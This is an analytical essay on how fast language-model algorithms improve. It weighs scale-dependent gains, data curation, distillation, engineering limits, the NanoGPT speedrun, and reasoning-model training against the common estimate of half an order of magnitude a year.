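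Most of the benefit therefore comes as a jump when a developer adopts the design. At half an order of magnitude a year, a sevenfold jump equals 1.7 years of progress and a 20-fold jump equals 2.6 years. To sustain that rate through transitions alone, the field would need a jump in this range about every two years.

Developers have also already made much of the gain available from mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3, which uses this design, took 2.8 million GPU hours for its final training run, while Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson credits mixture of experts with part of the difference, along with a more efficient form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. Large gains thus continued after the data rule was corrected, but adopting mixture of experts, like that correction, is a step a developer can take only once.

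### Fixed and rolling references

Researchers can compare each year's methods with the same old method every time (a fixed reference) or with the previous year's methods (a rolling reference).

A hypothetical laboratory uses a basic design whose advantage over an old method doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Its training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so this advantage grows by a factor of 1.41 a year. Each year the laboratory also discovers improvements worth a factor of 1.5 at any scale.

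| Situation | Yearly gain, fixed reference | Yearly gain, rolling reference |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows, discoveries continue | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Compute grows, discoveries stop | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Compute stays flat, discoveries continue | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Compute stays flat, discoveries stop | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After four years of growth and discovery, the laboratory's methods have gained a factor of 20 over the fixed reference but only a factor of 5 over the methods it started with.

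In November 2026 Davidson argued that AI companies probably re-measure their progress every few months against recent methods, so their measurements would not be inflated by much. His concern was a software intelligence explosion with a roughly constant supply of chips. He agreed that scale-dependent gains make one less likely, but thought the effect was small.

A rolling reference does not remove all of the inflation, because new methods can also be scale-dependent. In Davidson's invented example, the company measures a gain of 3.3 in a year when its training compute triples. It could remove the effect of growing compute by training with its 2026 methods at the 2025 level of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the older methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5, and the growth in compute has inflated the measured gain by about a third.

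Measuring more often reduces this effect. Suppose the year's new methods arrive in four equal steps, and the company measures each one after three months. Compute then has less time to grow between discovery and measurement, so the inflation over the year falls from 33% to about 7%.

Davidson is guessing about how companies calculate their gains, and he calls on them to publish the data needed to check. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that frontier companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. This gives Davidson's guess some indirect support, because such figures would be of little use to a company unless it compared new methods with ones it might otherwise use.

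Even if Davidson is right about the companies, his reply can't be used to defend the figure of half an order of magnitude a year. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend to published models from the LSTM era onward, and did not use companies' measurements against their own recent methods. The reply applies to claims such as the rumoured tenfold yearly gains inside laboratories, which Davidson suspects were measured that way.

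Frequent measurement also can't show whether the company would have found the new methods without more compute. It prevents a company from crediting an old discovery with growing gains, but the next discovery may have been possible only because training runs had grown.

### Whether more compute makes new methods easier to find

Tillman compares two views of research. If gains are the same at every scale, researchers draw on a single set of possible improvements, and larger training runs don't make any of them more valuable. If gains depend on scale, each increase in compute makes some methods useful that previously had no effect or one too weak to notice.

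In the second picture, good methods become easy to notice. Tillman imagines that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times, so researchers would easily see the improvement. At small scale, however, a poorly tuned version of a better method can lose to a well-tuned version of an old one.

Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that a method that will matter at large scale can bring only a modest benefit in a small experiment, or even reduce performance. If growth in compute slows, laboratories may lose some of the benefit of known methods and fail to recognise new ones.

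Davidson had earlier objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few organisations could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory is now much larger than it used to be. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips is small compared with training GPT-4, but it uses far more compute than most researchers had a few years earlier. This reply is reasonable, but it also implies that laboratories can detect scale-dependent gains without a full-size training run.

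Tillman thinks scale dependence could move a forecast in either direction. It lowers the estimate of past progress at constant compute, which suggests slower progress in future. But it also makes the past less relevant, since the methods that become useful at 10²⁷ or 10³² FLOP may differ greatly from those available at 10²². His reasons for expecting more room for improvement at large scale are mostly analogies, such as the greater benefit of organising 10,000 people well than ten. The case for a slower rate is based on measurements, although these come from small models.

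### Forecasts with growing compute and with constant compute

If training compute keeps growing, the main risk is double counting. A forecaster who starts from current models usually estimates the benefit of more compute from the scaling curves of current methods, which already include the transformer's steep improvement with scale. A rate of algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs includes part of the same benefit, so adding it to the forecast counts that part twice. In the invented laboratory, the forecaster should add a factor of 1.5 a year, not 2.1.

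In the reconstruction, algorithmic progress since the 2017 transformer has also been about a factor of 1.5 a year. At that rate, four years would bring roughly 0.65 orders of magnitude of progress, a third of the two orders in the usual projection. This estimate would be too low if better data contributed much.

Estimates from recent models suggest that progress did not slow this much. Mertens and colleagues used data that begin in October 2022, when transformers were standard and the corrected data rule was already public. Ho, Denain and colleagues measured the effect of compute from how transformer models scale. The LSTM therefore can't have inflated the two groups' estimates of about 3.5 and 6 times a year.

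These results count strongly against the claim that progress depends on repeating the earlier transitions, but they don't show that pre-training methods kept improving at the old rate. Both estimates include gains from better data and some post-training, and developers were adopting mixture of experts during the same period. When Mertens and colleagues used only models from major developers, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

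The case against the usual projection is stronger if training compute stops growing, because past transitions would then add no further gains, even when measured against a fixed reference. Continued progress would have to come from discoveries that help at the existing scale, or from better data and post-training.

Recent evidence suggests that algorithmic progress is possible without larger training runs. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. This is hard to explain if better algorithms only reflect larger training runs. However, this evidence does not show how fast model designs are improving, because capabilities also depend on data and reinforcement learning.

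In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho was more doubtful about progress at constant compute. He accepted that researchers might find many improvements that work at any scale, or a few with very large effects at existing scales. He thought both kinds were probably hard to find, since otherwise researchers would already have found them. He thought automated researchers might do better, but did not expect them to remove the limit set by compute entirely.

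"Constant compute" can also mean either a limit on the largest training run or a constant total supply of chips. A laboratory could still run more experiments below a limit on training runs, but if its total supply is constant, experiments, training and the AI systems doing the research all have to share the chips. Tillman and Davidson discuss this harder case in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Automated researchers with little compute for experiments could struggle to find methods that help only at large scale.

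## Gains at a fixed scale: data, model design and engineering

A developer whose training compute has stopped growing can still improve a model with better training text, a better design or training method, or engineering that gets more work out of the same chips. Experiments and cost comparisons with small models suggest that these improvements together have had the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 1.6 to 2 each year since 2019, or 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. Better data probably contributed the most.

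### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Forecasters usually attribute to algorithms any progress that compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of this progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 although the two have practically identical designs and training setups. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which closely match what benchmarks measure.

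The comparison doesn't hold compute fixed, because Qwen3's datasets were also larger. As a cleaner test, Millidge proposed training an older and a newer model recipe on both older and newer data, with the same compute each time. He expected the data to matter much more than the recipe.

In September 2026, researchers published a version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers the model's design, its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and settings such as the learning rate. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. UltraFineWeb is much larger and more carefully filtered than OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit.

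The researchers trained all 49 combinations with about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and some of them with amounts of compute ranging from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Factor per year | OOMs per year |
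|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 0.18 |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 0.09 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 | 0.20 |

The yearly rate of 1.57 implies a combined gain of 15, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44. The newest recipe adds only about a quarter to the gain from the newest data alone. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they reverted several model components together. This may be because the combined system matches the 2019 score with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and newer designs may help less at that scale.

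At 1.57 times a year, four years would bring about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with the two that forecasters usually assume. The researchers give several reasons why their rate is lower than the threefold rate of Ho and colleagues:

- Some methods pay off only in larger training runs or with longer passages of text.
- Every model used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so the results exclude any gain from better ones.
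- Methods that make a finished model cheaper to run don't count as savings in training.
- Another choice of recipes, datasets or benchmarks could have given quite different numbers. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText on these tests.
- The datasets don't include text that companies commission from experts, and the experiment didn't test methods of generating synthetic data.

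They also warn against concluding that research on model design hardly mattered. Much of that research keeps training stable and stops chips from running out of memory as models grow. Small experiments don't show this benefit, because small models rarely have those problems.

The large gain from data can't account for the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, because they used perplexity and mostly studied models trained on each test's own training set. The gain is more relevant to the newer, benchmark-based estimates. In the discussion of Millidge's post, one of Gundlach's coauthors said that their paper also measures gains in loss and doesn't claim that better data explains the unexplained part of the 2024 estimate.

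### How long better data can keep helping

Most of the datasets in the experiment are selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Better selection can bring a developer closer to the best possible subset of those pages, but it can't add pages to the archive. The researchers therefore describe curation as using up a finite stock.

Filtering may also help large models less. Poor text takes up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model may be able to absorb both poor and useful text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run might have to repeat it dozens of times. The researchers say this repetition works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. The shortage is worse because developers often train models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

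They did not test this argument above 10¹⁹ FLOP, and there is some evidence against it. Gundlach considers data a prime example of a scale-dependent improvement. In published training curves for FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, he sees large savings early in training, then a roughly constant advantage, and then a widening gap.

Developers can also pay for new data. Millidge wrote that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written and human-labelled examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories. He guessed that this spending was growing three- to fourfold a year, but had no firm figures. Commenters on his post argued that the supply of web text was no longer a serious limit, since companies now identify skills their models lack and make data to teach them. Much of that data is for reinforcement learning.

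If the commenters are right, progress from data can continue, but it depends on spending. A company can reuse a better optimiser in every later model at almost no cost, but expert-written chemistry problems mostly improve a model's chemistry, and the company has to buy another set for the next subject. A forecaster who projects gains from data therefore also has to project spending on data.

### Distillation and the cost of a small model

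Distillation saves training compute because a large "teacher" model's outputs give a small "student" model many clean examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Such examples are rare in ordinary web text.

A database that lists only the student's compute understates the compute used to produce it. Suppose a small model needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score when it learns from ordinary text, but only 10²³ with the help of a teacher that took 10²⁵ to train. The database will show a tenfold gain in efficiency, although training both models took about 100 times the listed amount.

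*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, proposes that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year. A commenter objected that distillation should give a large gain only once, after which small models should improve only as fast as the models they are distilled from.

Byrnes replied with an example. Alice distils a frontier model into a student with 100 billion parameters. Bob distils a later, better frontier model into one with 40 billion. The two students may get the same scores, because Bob's better teacher makes up for his student's smaller size. The cost of reaching those scores has then fallen, although the distillation method hasn't changed.

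In this example all the later progress comes from better teachers, so it would stop if frontier models stopped improving. Distillation can speed up catch-up progress for years without raising the rate at the frontier. A partial exception is training a model on answers that it, or a similar model, produced after thinking for much longer. This might also improve a developer's best model.

### Byrnes's five kinds of improvement

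Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five categories. He has no experience training them and offers his numbers as rough guesses, but the categories are useful because they have different limits.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | Mixture of experts, better optimisers | Under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
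| Methods for long passages | Forms of attention that need less memory | Very important, but no number |
| Engineering for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written text, filtering, distillation | Important, but no general number |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture well | Reinforcement learning, images, tools | None |

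His limit of 10 for core learning methods is roughly the product of three guesses. He allows up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five refinements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for methods they left out. The total comes to about 30% a year.

The guess for mixture of experts may be much too low. Replacing it with the sevenfold gain that Tian and colleagues predicted at 10²² FLOP raises the product to 21, or a factor of about 1.5 a year. Using the corresponding figure of about 26 from Krajewski and colleagues raises it to 78, or a factor of 1.7 a year. The highest of these rates is still far below a factor of 3 a year.

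A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that he had also missed many other improvements, and listed more than a dozen methods from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. The commenter estimated that the optimiser Muon alone gives about a twofold gain. One of the paper's authors replied that later methods such as Muon were important but outside the paper's scope, which ends in mid-2023. Recent methods matter more than old ones for a forecast, which supports the commenter. But the combined gain from the listed methods is unknown, because gains from separate components often don't multiply.

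The commenter's other evidence was a comparison of three model families on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending to a passage. DeepMind's Gopher, trained in 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter took this as a large gain that didn't come from distillation or synthetic data.

Byrnes suggested that Gopher's data could explain it, since DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. He also pointed out that the most efficient family was the oldest, which is not what we would expect if efficiency improved over time. That fits better with Whitfill's point that laboratories differ in hidden ways.

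### The ceiling on engineering, and Amodei's fourfold estimate

Engineering can cut the time and cost of training without changing the number of operations. If a program uses 30% of a chip's peak speed and an engineer raises this to 60%, training takes half as long with the same FLOP. Measures based on training compute don't count this gain.

Byrnes argues that such gains can't continue exponentially on fixed hardware, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip and no number can take up less than one bit. He guesses that engineers might make a careless first version 20 times faster, and still find another threefold speedup many months later.

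The commenter who listed the missing methods also collected figures for the share of peak speed that large training runs have achieved:

| Training run | Year | Chips | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | about 16,000 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 | 39% |

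The range is less than twofold over six years, which supports the ceiling but also suggests that engineering raised the efficiency of large runs by much less than 20-fold. Much of this engineering only keeps efficiency from falling as chips get faster and developers connect more of them.

This kind of engineering work is easy to count twice. In Byrnes's example, a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company could record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who also counted the new chips at full value would be counting the same improvement twice.

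Byrnes suspects double counting in a well-known estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that the yearly gain was "maybe ~4x". Amodei started from an earlier estimate of 1.68 times a year, which matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. He thought progress had probably sped up considerably since then.

A fourfold gain each year for seven years would multiply to about 16,000-fold. Byrnes could not find enough improvements to explain even a looser reading of at least 3,000-fold. Commenters answered that Amodei was describing the current rate, which could be higher than in earlier years because the field now has many more researchers. Byrnes doubted this because he expected the easiest improvements to have come first.

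Amodei's wording suggests another explanation, which is that his fourfold rate includes cheaper hardware. He listed new hardware as one thing that lowers the cost of a given result, and he noted that the older estimate left out both hardware and the efficiency of running on it. Hardware improves by about 1.3 times a year, so if his rate includes it, roughly threefold remains for software. That threefold would include engineering gains that Ho and colleagues did not measure, so it is weak support for their figure.

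### Where nanochat's 600-fold saving came from

Nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets us compare these sources in one example. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 chips for a week. By January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, after about three hours of training that cost $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

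Byrnes suggested how the saving might divide up:

| Source | Factor over seven years | Factor per year | Share of the total (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 | 28% |
| Core learning methods | 5 | 1.26 | 25% |
| Engineering | 2.5 | 1.14 | 14% |
| Total | 600 | 2.5 | 100% |

Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9 times a year. Only data and core learning methods reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40, or 1.7 times a year. This last rate is the one comparable to the half an order of magnitude a year in forecasts, and on a logarithmic scale it is less than half as large.

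Byrnes did not check the division in detail, but the operation counts are consistent with it. A three-hour nanochat run takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI didn't publish how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, but 12 to 20 passes are plausible and would have taken about 1.2 to 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. So the number of operations fell by a factor of about 27 to 44.

The line between hardware and engineering is less clear. Nvidia's H100 chips can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and nanochat uses 8-bit arithmetic for part of its training. The speed-up needed both a chip that supports 8-bit arithmetic and software that keeps the model accurate at low precision. A forecaster can count the speed-up as hardware or software progress, but not as both.

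Better text probably explains only part of the factor of 8 for data. Gundlach estimates that text quality alone was worth a factor of 2 to 4 over this period. GPT-2 also went over a small dataset many times, while newer small models usually see each passage once. Switching to fresh text is another change that a developer can make only once. The saving might also be smaller on another measure, because Nanochat trains on educational web pages and CORE tests knowledge and reasoning.

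### The NanoGPT speedrun

Many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a sample of FineWeb. The starting point was a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Each record comes with its code, so the records form an unusually complete history of progress on one fixed task.

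| Date | Record time | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | n/a |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15-fold |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31-fold |
| October 2026, previous record | 39.9 seconds | 68-fold |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | about 400-fold |

In the first eight months, contestants were largely catching up with existing techniques. METR (2026) classified the 77 records up to March 2026, with help from an AI model. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing work 3-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Most of the speed-up also came from simple changes, as contributions that METR rated shallow or moderate account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold total.

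The fast early pace therefore doesn't measure how quickly people discover new methods. From January 2025 to March 2026, the speed-up was about 1.9 times a year. Gundlach's rate of about 1.6 times a year at fixed data and model size comes from comparing the contest with the original 2019 GPT-2. METR also cites an analysis by Whitfill that gives a similar rate.

Gundlach also estimated the number of operations behind each record. Until early 2026, nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and all other engineering contributed only about a 1.1-fold gain. This fits the ceiling argument, because the starting program was already well engineered. He roughly estimates that such engineering had produced a gain of a little over twofold between 2019 and 2024.

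The contest shows model design improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, compared with 1.24 in the September 2026 experiment. Part of the difference may be overfitting, since contestants tune their settings to one model size and one target loss. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects that some of the changes won't help larger models, but others clearly do. Gains were similar in a parallel contest with a 350-million-parameter model, and Muon, which first appeared in the speedrun, is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

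### Whether returns diminish

The record stayed near three minutes for about half a year, until July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalled an earlier impression that the contest had reached its limit. The post lists 16 changes behind the fall, with rough estimates of the time each one saved. None saved more than 4 seconds. Changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds in total, and engineering changes about 9.

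In a later study of the contest, METR (2026) estimated how much work each improvement took. Before the 19th record, a 1% speed-up cost about $200 of labour, because contestants could borrow ideas others had already developed. From then until April 2026, a 1% speed-up cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of labour. That cost stayed roughly constant while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

METR had expected the effort per 1% improvement to rise. Two leading contestants said that good ideas became harder to find, but that their own tools and intuition improved. Constant effort per 1% means that steady work produces steady exponential progress, which a forecaster needs in order to project the rate. However, the estimate depends on those two interviews and on AI-generated guesses about working hours. The record time only halved over this period, and METR doubts that the effort would stay constant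 over a wider range.

A commenter on Byrnes's post got a less favourable result by fitting a curve to the record times. Doubling the number of records cut the time by about 43% up to the 12th record and by about 31% after it. On this curve, each new record brings a smaller percentage gain than the last. METR found no such decline after the 19th record, but a twofold change in speed is too small to show which description is right.

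Tighter rules seem to leave less room for improvement. A separate track of the contest allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings, and counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 training runs on this track in two weeks and cut the best result from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of 2%.

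In the main contest, two records in 2026 broke the pattern of small gains. The first cut the time by 41%, from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds, by combining several changes, including 8-bit arithmetic and a very large table of short token sequences. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the second, which cut the time by another 83%. If the earlier pace of 1.9 times a year had continued from March, the record in late October would have been about 59 seconds instead of 6.7.

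Brunborg's method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text showing which tokens most often follow a given sequence. During training and testing, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This helps most with text that recurs only occasionally, which small models memorise poorly. On some passages that appear only one to five times in the table's source text, including lines from *Moby-Dick*, the hints cut the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. But most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases.

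The result shows that even a heavily optimised task can have a large improvement left, but it isn't clearly a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The hints let the system use text that the model never trained on, and they lower loss without necessarily improving reasoning. Ho and colleagues excluded models that look up text, so their rate would not have included this record. A large model can remember more rare text itself, so it would probably benefit less. The approach may still be useful outside the contest, since an earlier record with a similar table drew on Engram, a method from DeepSeek.

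## Reasoning and reinforcement learning, which the original figure leaves out

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hard problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The 2024 study measured progress only by how well models predict such text. Its estimated rate of progress could therefore be right for pre-training and still understate how fast AI systems are becoming more capable.

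### How a model improves without a lower loss

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks the answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts at each mathematics problem. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. OpenAI used this kind of training for o1, the first reasoning model, released in preview in September 2024.

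Pre-training loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning or of letting the model think longer before it answers. Researchers calculate the loss by having the model predict existing text one token at a time, without working through the problem before each prediction. Whether the model would reach the right answer by itself hardly affects the loss.

Training a model to reason can improve it substantially with little extra compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, scores 139.7. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about 18% more total training compute. The 6.6-point gain is roughly what the best non-reasoning models gained in a year. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 that August. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for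 GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

To study what this training changes inside a model, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pre-trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made correct moves that the model already favoured more likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

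The models got much better at solving a puzzle on a single attempt, but for all except the smallest model, the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts hardly rose. Most benchmark scores reflect single attempts, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning probably comes from models more reliably solving problems they could already sometimes solve.

### Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate

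In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of the new method in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They calculated how many times more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT series, then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. They divided this by the training compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built from. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the result was about 9 times.

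They repeated the calculation on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and a mock version of the American AIME. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. The gains ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 100, with a central estimate of about 10. A tenfold gain equals two years of progress at half an order of magnitude a year. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

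The estimate is rough because Ho and Berg had few data points and had to guess which models to pair. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Their curve also attributes all of the earlier improvement in the GPT series to compute, although pre-training methods improved too. This overstates the effect of compute, so the true gain from reasoning could be larger than they estimated.

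The gain also depends on the task. On about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. They showed little advantage at writing fiction or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

A compute-equivalent gain in training also does not count the compute needed to run the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compared the results with and without extended thinking and attributed about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the training and half to the longer thinking, or roughly a factor of three each.

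Toby Ord of the University of Oxford attributes more of the gain to longer thinking in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). Using Epoch AI's data on the same Claude models, he found that training raised the score only modestly at a given number of tokens, while reasoning about 30 times longer raised it much more. The half of the gain that Ho and Berg attribute to training includes some benefit from longer answers, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes more even with extended thinking turned off. But the split depends partly on how the gains are counted, because training enables the model to use the extra tokens well.

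### The faster rise of Epoch's index

The highest ECI score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. Epoch AI obtained these rates by fitting a straight line to each group's record-setting models. The reasoning group had 13, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the non-reasoning group had 10, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

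The fitted lines also show a jump. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace.

Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models is partly a comparison of earlier and later models. Nobody can tell from these data how fast non-reasoning models would have improved after early 2025.

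An earlier analysis by Epoch AI seems to conflict with the idea that reasoning models caused the change. It found that progress sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning model came out. But the analysis required the old and new trend lines to meet, which rules out a jump. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the non-reasoning line in about February 2024, so a sudden jump in September would appear as a break several months too early.

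Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully in April 2026, using four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon for software tasks
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, and repeated this as they added later models. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, the exception being WeirdML. A one-time jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before best described those three. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the current rate of growth can't be determined from this test.

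WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on these conditions. This may explain the result, although the record includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three accelerating measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check the answers, so progress in other areas may have sped up less.

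These trends don't measure algorithmic progress alone, because capability also rises when developers use more compute for training or for answering. Suppose that 6 points a year had come from one order of magnitude of effective compute, split evenly between training compute and algorithms. At that rate, 14 points a year would take 2.3 orders. If training compute still supplied half an order a year, algorithms would have to supply the other 1.8, a factor of nearly 70 a year. Ho's guess for all training is much lower, at 10, and longer thinking probably accounts for much of the difference.

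### A one-off step or a lastingly faster rate

Developers can adopt reasoning training only once, as they could the transformer. If it brought a single tenfold gain, a forecaster should count that gain once and then return to the older rate. However, in the almost two years since the jump, the index has kept climbing faster than it did before. Ord offers an explanation that would make this faster climb temporary too.

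He argues that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently but began from such a small base that developers could scale it up at little extra cost. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that using 100 times more compute for answering raised its score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning.

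When reinforcement learning uses only 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the total. Once the two stages use equal amounts, the same increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that its Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further scaling of reinforcement learning would greatly increase total training compute.

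Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts whose scale OpenAI had removed. It also argues that the methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a recipe called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used. Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude needed, so Ord's 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold. The experiments used far less compute than OpenAI's models, but they show that the slope isn't fixed. If researchers keep finding such improvements and extending the training to new kinds of task, the faster rate could last.

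The index rose from 153.1 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 17 points a year, so it did not slow down in the months after Ord wrote. This is good evidence that the gain was more than a single jump in 2024. It doesn't show that the faster pace will last, because Ord's argument also allows for one or two more rounds of cheap scaling.

No model had beaten the June record by 1 September 2026, but the trend's 90% prediction interval is wide enough to allow such a gap. If the trend continues, the score will be about 170 on 1 January 2027, with an interval of 166 to 176. If progress returned to the older pace after June 2026, the score would be about 166, so a January result could hardly distinguish between the two explanations. Their predictions would differ by about seven points by June 2027.

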